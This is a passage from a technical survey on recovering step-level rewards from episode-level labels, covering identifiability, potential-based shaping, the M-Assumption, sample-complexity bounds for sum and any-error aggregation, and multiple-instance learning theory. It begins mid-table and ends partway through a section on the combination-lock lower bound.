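| Add $c$ to every step, with episodes of equal length | Yes | No | No |
| Add $c$ to every step, with episodes of different lengths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shaping with potential 0 at the start and end | No | No | No |
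| Double every reward | Yes | Only with a known noise level | No |
| Add $c$ to A and subtract it from B, which always occur together in the data | No | No | Yes, if a policy can take one without the other |

The last row is the dangerous case because the learned rewards fit all the data, but a policy trained on them may take A without B and receive a reward unrelated to A's true value.

### Passes, failures and masked steps

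Under the any-error rule, we can identify wrong steps by deduction. Suppose episode AB passes, while AC and DE fail. A and B must be sound, since an episode with a wrong step can't pass. C must then be wrong, because AC failed and A is sound. D, E or both are wrong, but these labels don't determine which.

Episode labels determine whether a step is sound in only two cases. A step is certainly sound if it occurs in a passing episode, and certainly wrong if it occurs in a failing episode whose other steps are all certainly sound. Any other step could be either. If every step that isn't certainly sound is wrong, all the labels fit, because each failing episode contains a wrong step. The labels still fit if a step outside the two cases is sound instead, because every failing episode that contains it also contains another wrong step.

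A wrong step can hide whether other steps in the same episode are wrong. If a new episode AD fails, D is wrong, but E is still undetermined, because D alone explains why DE failed. To determine E, the learner needs to see it in an episode with no other wrong steps. If an agent takes a certain action only after it has already made a mistake, no such episode exists for that action.

Jia and colleagues exclude this situation with what they call the M-Assumption. Let $S$ be any set of sound instances that has some chance of appearing in an episode. The assumption is that a single number $M$ exists such that, for every such set,

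$$\frac{P(\text{the episode fails and contains an instance from } S)}{P(\text{the episode passes and contains an instance from } S)} \le M .$$

Sound instances may thus appear more often in failing episodes than in passing ones, but only up to a fixed ratio.

The condition has a concrete meaning when the instances are prefixes of a chain of reasoning. Let $S$ contain one correct prefix $x$. An episode contains $x$ exactly when it begins with $x$. Let $q$ be the probability that an episode beginning with $x$ passes. Dividing both probabilities in the ratio by the probability of $x$ gives

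$$\frac{1 - q}{q} \le M, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \ge \frac{1}{1 + M}.$$

The model that generated the data must have at least this chance of finishing correctly from every correct prefix. For $M = 9$, the chance must be at least 10%.

Checking single prefixes is enough. If $S$ contains several prefixes, we can discard any that extend another member of $S$. Every episode that contains a member of $S$ begins with exactly one of the remaining prefixes, so the probabilities for $S$ are sums of the probabilities for those prefixes, and the same bound holds.

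Long chains need a large $M$. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, and each step is correct with probability 0.8 if all the earlier ones were correct. After a correct first step, the chance that the other 19 are all correct is about 1.4%, so $M$ has to be at least 68. The assumption still holds, because it allows any finite $M$.

Jia and colleagues' assumption fails for a problem that the model never solves. Every correct prefix for that problem occurs only in failing chains, so a learner could call the whole chain wrong from its first step without contradicting any label. The same is true of a correct opening from which the model never reaches the answer. Jia and colleagues describe the assumption as mild. It seems mild for problems that the model sometimes solves, but much less so for problems at the edge of its ability, where a developer would most like to find the errors.

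If the assumption holds, the episode labels determine the label of every instance. A sound instance must appear in some passing episode, so an instance that never does is wrong. In the example, D and E are both labeled wrong. If E is a harmless step that the agent takes only after D, the assumption is false and E is mislabeled. Using prefixes as instances avoids this mistake, since a prefix that includes D contains an error whether or not E is harmless. Jia and colleagues use the assumption to prove that, with softmax pooling, the true prefix labels are the unique optimum of training.

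### Scores that depend on the whole prefix

The rank condition relies on the same step type appearing in different episodes. If a step's score may depend on everything that came before it, as in a model with a large hidden state, two steps must share a score only if their entire histories match. The sum rule then constrains the scores very little.

In the ticket example, scoring each step by the change in the peak-end rater's running judgement reproduced the label. The same works for any function $g$ that gives a number to each prefix, as long as it is zero before the first step and equals the return at the end of a complete episode. With $\tau_{:t}$ for the prefix that ends at step $t$, the scores are

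$$r_t = g(\tau_{:t}) - g(\tau_{:t-1}),$$

and they fit every label, whatever values $g$ takes in between.

For example, the episodes XYZ and XYW have the same first two steps, but XYZ has return 4 and XYW has return 0. The learner can choose $g$ freely after X and after XY.

| $g$ after X | $g$ after XY | Scores for X, Y, Z | Scores for X, Y, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, −2 |
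| 10 | −5 | 10, −15, 9 | 10, −15, 5 |

All three rows fit the labels perfectly. They agree only that Z scores 4 more than W, because Z and W follow the same prefix and lead to different returns. The scores for X and Y are arbitrary. In the second row, $g$ after XY is the average return if Z and W are equally likely, so the scores for Z and W, 2 and −2, show how much each changed the expected result. That may be useful, but the labels are no more evidence for this row than for the other two.

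The ambiguity is a form of potential-based shaping in which the state is the whole prefix, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. However, it makes it nearly impossible to tell from the recovered rewards which step went wrong.

A trained model still produces definite scores, because its architecture and training select one $g$ from the many that fit. With a small penalty on the squares of the six scores, $g$ would be close to 2/3 after X and 4/3 after XY, which spreads part of the return over the shared steps. A model that sees only the current step must give that step the same score in every episode, so the rank condition applies again. Two developers could train different architectures on the same labels and get the same predicted returns, but disagree about which steps were at fault.

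Something similar can happen under the any-error rule. The maximum-pooling model of Jia and colleagues made meaningful predictions only at the last prefix. The M-Assumption doesn't prevent such a collapse, because it concerns what unlimited data would determine, and a training run may stop at a worse solution.

Limiting the model's memory reduces the freedom but doesn't remove it. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) study rewards whose memory is a small machine with a fixed number of nodes, each representing a stage of the task. They infer the machine from an agent's policy rather than from episode labels. If the task has $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and the machine has at most $u$ nodes, histories longer than $|\mathcal{S}|u^2$ steps add no further constraint on the machine's structure. For 10 states and 3 nodes, that limit is 90 steps.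 Several machines can still make the same policy optimal, so Shehab and colleagues aim only to find one that does, preferably with as few nodes as possible.

### Measuring what the label hides

The cases so far were all or nothing: the labels either determined a reward or didn't. Ren and Xie define a number that also covers the cases in between, the Reward Process Coefficient. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the episodes, and let $R(\tau; r)$ be the label that the aggregation rule $\sigma$ gives to episode $\tau$ under step rewards $r$. The coefficient is

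$$\kappa_\mu(\sigma) = \sup_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_t - r'_t)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau; r) - R(\tau; r'))^2\big]} .$$

The numerator measures how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ, and the denominator measures how much their labels differ. The supremum (sup) gives the largest ratio over all pairs of candidates that the learner allows. A large coefficient means two quite different sets of rewards produce almost the same labels.

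In the ABC example, suppose the three episodes are equally likely and each type has one reward wherever it occurs. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the differences between two candidate values for A, B and C. The ratio simplifies to

$$\frac{2(a^2 + b^2 + c^2)}{(a^2 + b^2 + c^2) + (a + b + c)^2},$$

which is largest when $a + b + c = 0$. The coefficient is therefore 2, so the labels reflect any difference between step rewards reasonably well.

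If rewards can depend freely on position, two candidates can differ only in that the second has $c$ more at every first step and $c$ less at every second step. The numerator is then $c^2 + c^2 = 2c^2$, and the denominator is zero because the constants cancel in every episode. Ren and Xie count a positive number divided by zero as infinite, so the coefficient for an unrestricted sum is infinite. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the result is the same if there is room for a small $c$. The coefficient can be finite only if the set of candidates excludes such pairs.

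This looks at first like a contradiction, since Ren and Xie prove that a learner can find a good policy from labels that are sums. An appendix to their paper even compares the sum rule to a coefficient of 1. The wording there is careful, though. They don't claim that the coefficient equals 1, only that the sum rule permits a bound on the policy's shortfall as good as if it did. The reason is that their proof for sums never needs the error at each step. Let $\delta_t$ be the error in the learned reward at step $t$. For a policy $\pi$, the proof uses

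$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\Big]\Big)^2 \le T\, C(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_t \delta_t\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $C(\pi)$ measures how well the collected data cover the steps that $\pi$ takes. Both sides contain only the total error in an episode. If the learner moves a constant from one step to another, the total error stays at zero and so does the harm to the policy.

The coefficient does matter for recovering the step rewards themselves. In another appendix, Ren and Xie bound the error of the recovered rewards by a quantity proportional to $\kappa_\mu(\sigma)$, which doesn't limit the error when the coefficient is infinite. A better analysis couldn't fix this, because the two candidates above give every episode exactly the same label.

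Other aggregation rules can hide rewards for different reasons. Suppose the label is the largest step reward, the last step is always worth 1 and earlier steps are worth less. Every label is then 1, whatever the earlier steps are worth, and the coefficient is again infinite. Ren and Xie also consider a game-over rule, which adds up rewards through the first one that is zero or negative and ignores the rest. Under this rule, a ten-step episode that fails at step 3, with rewards of 1, 1 and −1, gets a label of 1, the same as one that earns 0.1 at every step.

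### Which uses need the true step rewards

To choose the best of several finished episodes, a model only has to rank them correctly. The step scores, and even their totals, can be wrong as long as the totals put the episodes in the right order.

Training a policy requires more than a correct ranking of episodes if chance affects the outcome. Suppose a safe action leads to an episode worth 1, while a risky one leads with equal probability to an episode worth 0 or one worth 3. The risky action is better because it averages 1.5. A model that values the safe episode at 2 and the other two correctly still ranks all three in the right order, but it makes the safe action look better. The learner therefore needs the right differences between returns, up to a common scale. It still doesn't need the right step rewards, as long as the new policy takes steps that the data cover.

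Moving the learned rewards to a new environment is riskier. Shaping alone does no harm if the potential depends only on the state, because Ng and colleagues' result holds for any environment. But moving value between A and B can do harm if the two always occurred together in the old environment and an agent can take them separately in the new one. The learned rewards still rank the old episodes correctly, so checking that ranking doesn't reveal the problem.

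Any use that depends on individual steps within an episode needs the step rewards themselves, or at least their signs and order. Stopping an agent when its running total falls too low requires values of $g$ in the middle of the episode, which the labels may not constrain at all. Wrong step rewards can also mislead debugging. In the form example, a developer who reads the scores 7, −2 and 1 will try to fix how the agent fills in forms, even though it did that correctly.

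## How many labelled episodes are needed when the label is a sum of step rewards?

A learner may need a great many labelled episodes, even when unlimited labels would determine everything it needs to know, because each label is noisy and mixes the effects of many steps. Researchers understand this problem best for the sum rule. The number of episodes needed depends on the horizon $H$, which is the number of steps in an episode (written $T$ in the earlier formulas), and on whether the learner can choose which episodes to run.

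### Policies as lists of visit counts

Efroni and colleagues study a learner that runs $K$ episodes and picks a policy before each one. It estimates the step rewards by the regularised least squares described earlier, regressing the returns on the number of times each state-action pair occurred. Policies fit into the same linear scheme. Let $d_\pi$ list how often policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair in an average episode. The policy's expected return is then

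$$J(\pi) = d_\pi^\top r .$$

In the ABC example, a policy that produces AB 70% of the time and BC 30% of the time has average counts of 0.7 for A, 1 for B and 0.3 for C. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, its expected return is 3.6.

This turns the task into a linear bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees a noisy payoff. In a linear bandit, each option is a list of numbers, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for every option. Here the options are the policies' visit counts and the weights are the step rewards, so running one policy also gives the learner information about others that visit some of the same steps.

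The learner still has to try policies it knows little about. The first algorithm of Efroni and colleagues picks the policy that maximises

$$d_\pi^\top \hat r + \ell \sqrt{d_\pi^\top A^{-1} d_\pi}, \qquad A = D^\top D + \lambda I,$$

where $D$ is the table of visit counts so far and $\ell$ sets the size of the second term, a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the learner has seen 100 copies of episode AB and nothing else, and $\lambda = 1$. The square root is then about 0.10 for a policy that repeats AB and 0.71 for one that takes A alone. More copies of AB shrink the first number towards zero but leave the second near 0.71. The learner therefore has a lasting reason to try A without B, which is the episode it needs to meet the rank condition.

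Efroni and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how far the learner's episodes fall short of the best expected return in total. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and known transition probabilities, they prove that regret is at most about $SAH\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that sees every reward can achieve about $H\sqrt{SAK}$, even if it has to learn the transitions too. Dividing by $K$ gives the average shortfall per episode, so reaching an average shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes $(SAH)^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes under the first bound and $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ under the second. By this comparison, a learner that sees only totals needs $SA$ times as many episodes, which is 40 times as many with 10 states and 4 actions.

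The algorithm behind the first bound is impractical because finding the policy with the highest sum of estimate and bonus is computationally hard. A second algorithm uses Thompson sampling. It adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where data are scarce, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were true. It runs efficiently even when the learner must estimate the transitions, but its bound rises to $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$ to the sampling and another $\sqrt{S}$ to the unknown transitions, and they leave open whether a better method could remove them.

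A learner could also skip estimating the step rewards and use a policy-gradient method, which needs only an episode's total reward to adjust the probability of every action in it. However, Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with $H$ when exploration is difficult.

Later work weakened the dependence on the number of states. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, assume that a known list of features describes each state-action pair and that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. The learner then estimates one weight per feature instead of one reward per state-action pair, and neither its regret nor its computing time depends on the number of states. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit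 Feedback*, allow the step losses to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. With known transitions, they prove a regret of about $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ and a matching lower bound. They call it surprising that this regret equals the best known for policy-optimisation methods that see the loss of every step. Other methods might still gain from seeing each step's loss.

### Learning from a fixed set of episodes

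A developer often has a log of old episodes, each with a total score, and no way to run new ones. For this case, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie split the log in half and use least squares to fit a step-reward model to the totals in the first half. They then use the model to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, which can be passed to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

The danger is that the regression makes the totals accurate only for episodes like those in the log. These came from some data policy $\mu$, whereas the developer wants to know how a different policy $\pi$ would do. One way to measure the mismatch compares whole episodes:

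$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \sup_\tau \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)} .$$

The other compares single steps. If $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, then

$$C(\pi) = \max_t \sup_{s,a} \frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)}{d_t^\mu(s,a)} .$$

$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)$ can be far larger than $C(\pi)$. Suppose a task has 50 steps with two actions each, every action leads to the same next state, and $\mu$ picks at random. A policy that always takes the first action does so twice as often as $\mu$ at every step, so $C(\pi) = 2$. But $\mu$ produces that policy's exact sequence of actions only once in $2^{50}$ episodes on average, so $C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)$ is about $10^{15}$.

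With step rewards, a learner can correct its errors one step at a time, so $C(\pi)$ is the natural measure. With totals, it seems as though the learner would need $C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that $C(\pi)$ is enough. Let $f$ be the error in the learned reward of each step and $f(\tau)$ the sum of these errors over an episode. Their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma states that

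$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; H^3\, C(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big],$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the totals are nearly right on the old episodes, they stay nearly right on the new policy's episodes, as long as $C(\pi)$ is moderate.

The proof depends on the Markov property, which means that once we know the current state, the past gives no further information about the future. Take all the old episodes that pass through state $s$ at step $t$. The error accumulated before $s$ is independent of the error accumulated after it, so their variances add:

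$$\text{Var}\big(f(\tau) \mid s\big) = \text{Var}\big(f_{\text{before}} \mid s\big) + \text{Var}\big(f_{\text{after}} \mid s\big).$$

If $\mu$ visits $s$ often and the totals are accurate, both variances must be small. Every common route to $s$ must then accumulate nearly the same error, which we call $\Phi(s)$. The error on a step from $s$ to $s'$ is therefore close to $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. This is potential-based shaping again, and it cancels along the new policy's episodes as it does along the old ones.

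This may not hold in some states, but $\mu$ can visit those states only rarely, since otherwise the totals would be wrong more often. The new policy visits them at most $C(\pi)$ times as often as $\mu$ does, so they also contribute little to its error.

The lemma leads to a bound on the error in a policy's estimated return. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $n$ labelled episodes, the error is at most about

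$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Even with step rewards, some tasks need about $C(\pi)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

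The simple recipe needs $C(\pi)$ to be moderate for every policy the algorithm might output, because it fixes the reward model before choosing a policy. The researchers also give a pessimistic version, which fits a separate reward model for each candidate policy and needs good coverage only of the best policy.

For language models, the coverage assumption is much stronger than it looks. If the state is the whole text so far, the last state contains the entire episode, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that $C(\pi)$ then essentially reduces to $C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)$. In the 50-step example, letting the state record all earlier actions raises $C(\pi)$ from 2 to about $10^{15}$, although the task hasn't changed. The bound can still be useful if the new policy stays close to the old one. For example, if no step becomes more than 10% more likely, the ratio over 50 steps is at most $1.1^{50}$,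 or about 117. But if the new model reasons quite differently from the one that produced the data, the theorem gives little support to the claim that step labels are unnecessary.

### The price of one number per episode

A polynomial factor can still be expensive. At 50 steps, $H^3$ is 125,000. Ren and Xie therefore worked out the exact power of $H$ for learning from a fixed log. They let each step reward lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and $H$. Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one from about

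$$n \approx \frac{H^4\, C(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The algorithm evaluates each candidate policy pessimistically, using rewards and values that fit the data but make the policy look bad. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. For learners that see every step reward, they cite a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ from earlier work.

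Their hard case is the 50-step example with rewards added. It is a chain of $H$ steps with two actions each, and both actions lead to the same next step, so the learner has no transitions to discover. At every step, one action is worth $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, but the learner doesn't know which. Actions in the old episodes were chosen at random. For an episode with return $R$, the label is $H$ with probability $R/H$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $R$, but each episode gives only one random draw.

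We can see where $H^4$ comes from by following one step. Switching from the worse action to the better one raises the return by $\Delta$, which raises the probability of a high label by only $\Delta/H$. Detecting a difference that small takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ episodes. A policy that guesses at every step loses $H\Delta/2$ on average, so keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ means detecting gaps of roughly $\Delta = \varepsilon/H$. Substituting this gives

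$$\left(\frac{H}{\Delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one number, since the chain has no difficulties with exploration, transitions or coverage. The chain is more direct evidence for this than comparing the two lower bounds, because a lower bound for step rewards can't show that step rewards make learning easier. If the learner saw a separate coin flip for each step, giving a reward of 1 with probability $(1 \pm \Delta)/2$, it would need only about $1/\Delta^2 = H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on the same chain.

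Part of the difference comes from the noise in the label. If the label were the sum of those $H$ separate flips, the noise would grow only as $\sqrt{H}$, and the chain would need about $H/\Delta^2 = H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the label were the exact return, $H + 1$ suitable episodes would be enough, by the same linear algebra as in the ABC example. The $H^4$ rate therefore applies to labels with as much noise as is possible between 0 and $H$. That much noise is a reasonable assumption for a pass-or-fail label when the chance of passing rises steadily with the quality of the steps, but a careful rater's scores should be less noisy. If a pass instead requires every step to be right, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with $H$.

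Take $H = 50$ and accept a shortfall of 5, which is 10% of the highest possible return. Leaving out constants and coverage, the rates give

$$\frac{50^4}{5^2} = 250{,}000 \quad\text{with episode labels,} \qquad \frac{50^3}{5^2} = 5{,}000 \quad\text{with step rewards.}$$

A fixed fraction of $H$ is often a more sensible target than a fixed $\varepsilon$, because longer episodes have larger returns. With $\varepsilon = \alpha H$, the rates become $H^2/\alpha^2$ and $H/\alpha^2$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ they grow like this:

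| Steps per episode | Episodes with step rewards | Episodes with one label each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures show how the number of episodes needed grows, but they aren't estimates a developer can budget by. Ren and Xie prove their lower bound with a constant of $1/1024^2$, which would reduce 250,000 episodes to less than one. On the same scale, the earlier bound by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie grows as $H^3/\alpha^2$, which gives 12.5 million episodes at 50 steps, though it allows a single step to account for the whole return.

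The comparison also changes if we count judgements instead of episodes. Labelling every step of 5,000 50-step episodes takes 250,000 judgements, as many as labelling 250,000 whole episodes. At these rates, step labels save episodes but not judgements. They make sense when running an agent is expensive, while episode labels make sense when a program can check outcomes almost for free. On the chain, step labels would also save judgements, because $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes would be enough.

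### Comparisons instead of scores

For preferences, Ren and Xie use the logistic model described earlier, with its steepness written as $\gamma$. The algorithm stays almost the same. It fits the step rewards by logistic regression on differences between returns, where it previously used least squares on the returns. The main term in the bound keeps its dependence on $H$ and coverage, but it gains a factor that depends on the rater. The number of comparisons is multiplied by about $1 + 1/\alpha_C$, where

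$$\alpha_C = \frac{\gamma^2}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\gamma H}}{(1 + e^{\gamma H})^2} .$$

Ren and Xie treat this factor as a constant because they regard the preference model as fixed, but it depends on $H$ and can be very large. For $H = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a rater prefers an episode that is better by 5 about 62% of the time, and the factor is about 30,000. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the rater is more reliable and picks the better episode 73% of the time, but the factor rises to about 1.1 million.

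A more reliable rater makes the guarantee worse because the bound has to cover pairs whose returns differ by as much as $H$. A reliable rater almost always picks the better episode in such a pair, so the choice hardly shows whether the gap is 30 or 50. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie find a similar exponential dependence on the range of returns and regard it as a basic feature of the logistic model. The bound is a worst case, and a developer can avoid much of the problem by asking raters to compare episodes of similar quality. Still, "the same rate up to constants" does not mean that a comparison is about as informative as a score.

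### Limits when the learner explores

The tabular and linear results above rely on a simple form for the rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an exploring learner can do with more general reward functions, such as neural networks. Their bound uses the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$, the smallest value of $C$ that any single data distribution could achieve for all the policies under consideration. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about

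$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the function classes. This is within a factor of about $H$ of a comparable algorithm that sees every step reward. They prove a similar bound for preferences, where the learner compares each new episode with one from a fixed reference policy.

The algorithm has to choose its reward model and value function together, looking for a pair that fits the observed totals and predicts a high return. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious procedure, fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it, can fail no matter how many episodes the learner collects. Many reward models fit the early totals, and the fitted one may undervalue a step that the learner hasn't yet seen in an informative combination. The learner then avoids that step and never collects the episode that would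 correct the mistake.

If the environment is deterministic, the learner doesn't need a separate reward model. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ the best return available from the next state. The step reward is then $Q(s,a) - V(s')$, so the learner can add up these differences along each episode and fit a value function directly to the totals.

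Chen and colleagues also construct a family of two-step tasks in which learning from totals takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even though the learner knows all the transitions. Each reward is a generalised linear function, which is a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of $d$ features. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough with step rewards, but the number needed with totals grows exponentially with $d$, even to get within 0.1 of the best return.

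A simple identity illustrates how adding two rewards can hide so much. Suppose the first step is worth $x$ and the second is worth $\max(0, -x)$. The total is

$$x + \max(0, -x) = \max(0, x),$$

which is zero for every negative $x$. Now let $x = a^\top\theta - \tfrac12$, where the action $a$ is a direction in $d$-dimensional space and $\theta$ is an unknown target direction. The first reward gives a linear measurement of $\theta$, so a learner that sees it can work out the target from roughly $d$ different actions, or more if the measurements are noisy. The total stays at zero until the learner happens to pick an action close to the target. For a random direction, the probability of this is at most $e^{-d/8}$, which for $d = 200$ is about 1 in 70 billion.

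This doesn't contradict the polynomial bound, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is itself exponentially large when good actions can lie in exponentially many different directions and no single data set covers them all. A learner with step rewards doesn't need coverage here because it can exploit the shape of the reward function. Linear rewards avoid the problem because a sum of linear functions is still linear. The results of Efroni and colleagues and of Cassel and colleagues rely on this, so they don't automatically extend to curved reward functions.

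### A good policy from the wrong step rewards

The guarantees above bound how far the learned policy's expected return falls short of the best one, but not the error in any single step reward. On the chain, the learner can still move a constant from one step's reward to another's without changing any total. Increasing the number of labelled episodes from 250,000 to 250 million would not correct this.

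The labels do determine the difference in reward between the two actions available at the same step, because random choices in the log separate their effects. In tasks where actions lead to different states, even this difference may be wrong, since shaping can shift value between a step and its successors. Adding the best return available afterwards to each learned reward corrects the comparison, because shaping changes the resulting $Q(s,a)$ by the same amount for every action in a state. Where the data cover the alternatives, a developer looking for mistakes should therefore compare the learned $Q$ values of the actions available at a step rather than the learned rewards of different steps.

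## How many labelled episodes are needed when one bad step decides the label?

If a single wrong step makes an episode fail, a learner can often predict the labels of new episodes from few labelled episodes, but it can need exponentially many to find a policy that avoids wrong steps. The result on prediction comes from the classical theory of multiple-instance learning, with wrong steps as the positive instances and failed episodes as the positive bags.

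### If the steps are independent

The early theory dealt with the boxes that Dietterich and colleagues had fitted to molecules. Suppose $d$ numbers describe each step, and a step is wrong exactly when every number falls within its own fixed range. The wrong steps then fill a $d$-dimensional box, called an axis-parallel rectangle. The learner sees labelled episodes of $H$ steps and succeeds if, with high probability, it mislabels at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new episodes. This standard is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

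According to Auer's *On Learning from Ambiguous Information* (1998), Long and Tan gave the first proof that a learner can learn efficiently when one bad step decides an episode's label. They assumed that the steps in an episode are independent draws from one distribution, and that the features within a step are also independent. Auer, Long and Srinivasan later dropped the second assumption and reduced the number of episodes required.

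Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, found a simple reduction that also works for many rules other than rectangles. Take one step at random from each episode and give it the episode's label. A wrong step always gets "fail", which is correct. A sound step gets "pass" only if the other $H-1$ steps are sound as well. If each step is sound with probability $p$, then

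$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{wrong step}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound step}) = 1 - p^{H-1}.$$

The learner now has ordinary labelled steps, except that some sound ones carry the label "fail". Bad steps are never mislabelled and, because the steps are independent, every sound step has the same chance of a wrong label. Theorists call this one-sided random classification noise, and many learning algorithms work despite it. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels was also known to be efficiently learnable with this noise, although nobody had proved a general connection.

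The noise can be severe. With $p = 0.9$ and 5 steps, 34% of sound steps get the label "fail". With 50 steps, 99.4% do, so a given kind of sound step appears in a passing episode only about once in every 175 occurrences, on average.

Blum and Kalai also give a more efficient method for rectangles, which needs about $d^2H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. Auer combined it with earlier techniques to remove some of those factors. The resulting algorithm works by subtraction. If a fraction $q$ of episodes pass, independence implies $q = p^H$, so the learner can calculate $p = q^{1/H}$. Every step in a passing episode is sound, so these episodes show what sound steps look like. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the share of all steps whose first feature exceeds $x$, and $\gamma(x)$ the same share among steps from passing episodes. The share of all steps that are wrong and exceed $x$ is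 then

$$\beta(x) = \alpha(x) - p\,\gamma(x).$$

Suppose 30% of all steps exceed $x$, 25% of steps from passing episodes do, and $p = 0.9$. Then $\beta(x) = 0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.075$. The upper edge of the rectangle lies where $\beta$ falls to zero. Repeating this for each feature gives the whole rectangle, which identifies the wrong steps even though no label showed where any episode went wrong.

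If passing episodes are rare enough compared with $\varepsilon$, the algorithm drops the rectangle and treats every step as wrong. It then predicts "fail" for every episode, which satisfies the PAC standard because almost every episode fails.

Agents' steps are rarely independent. A sound step, such as an apology, that an agent takes only after a mistake always gets the label "fail" from its episode, so the reduction would classify it as wrong.

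### If the steps depend on each other

Auer, Long and Srinivasan also proved that rectangles become hard to learn without independence. If some algorithm could always find a suitable rectangle in time polynomial in $d$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the required confidence, RP would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check would have a fast randomised algorithm. Few computer scientists expect this to be true.

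Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, explain that such an algorithm could learn formulas like "(A and B) or (C and not A)", which was already known to be hard. An episode label has the same form, with "or" across steps and "and" across features. The episode fails if any step is in the rectangle, and a step is in the rectangle if all its features are in range. With enough features, each step can be used to test a different clause of the formula.

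This is a limit on computing time, and the number of labels turns out to be much less of a problem. Sabato and Tishby measure it by the VC dimension of a set of candidate rules, which is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. For a fixed accuracy, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension. If the rules for single steps have VC dimension $v$, the corresponding rules for episodes of up to $H$ steps have a VC dimension of at most

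$$\max\{16,\; 2v \log_2(2eH)\}.$$

With $v = 10$, the limit is about 135 for 20 steps and 248 for 1,000 steps. Episodes 50 times as long therefore need less than twice as many labels.

The proof counts labellings. Two rules can disagree about an episode only if they disagree about at least one of its steps, so the number of ways the rules can label $n$ episodes is at most the number of ways they can label the $nH$ steps in those episodes. Rules with VC dimension $v$ can label $nH$ steps in at most $(enH/v)^v$ ways. There are $2^n$ possible labellings of $n$ episodes, which exceeds this bound once $n$ is larger than roughly $v \log H$.

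The argument doesn't require independent steps, and it works for any known rule that turns binary step labels into a binary episode label. Sabato and Tishby prove that the logarithm can't be removed in general for rules such as "or". They also give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $H$, provided an efficient learner for single steps can handle one-sided errors. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) gives an efficient algorithm for learning to label bags when the combining rule is smooth and monotone, even if the instances in a bag follow different distributions. If the rule is an average, the bounds don't depend on the size of the bag.

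All these guarantees for dependent steps concern the episode label. Sabato and Tishby point out that if every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, every bag is positive, so we can't tell from the labels which instance is the positive one.

### A lock with a million combinations

Ren and Xie prove that the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps $H$. Their example turns the two-action chain from their proof for sums into a combination lock, where one action at each step is right and the episode passes only if all $H$ actions are right. The actions in the old episodes were again random, so each episode passed with probability $2^{-H}$.

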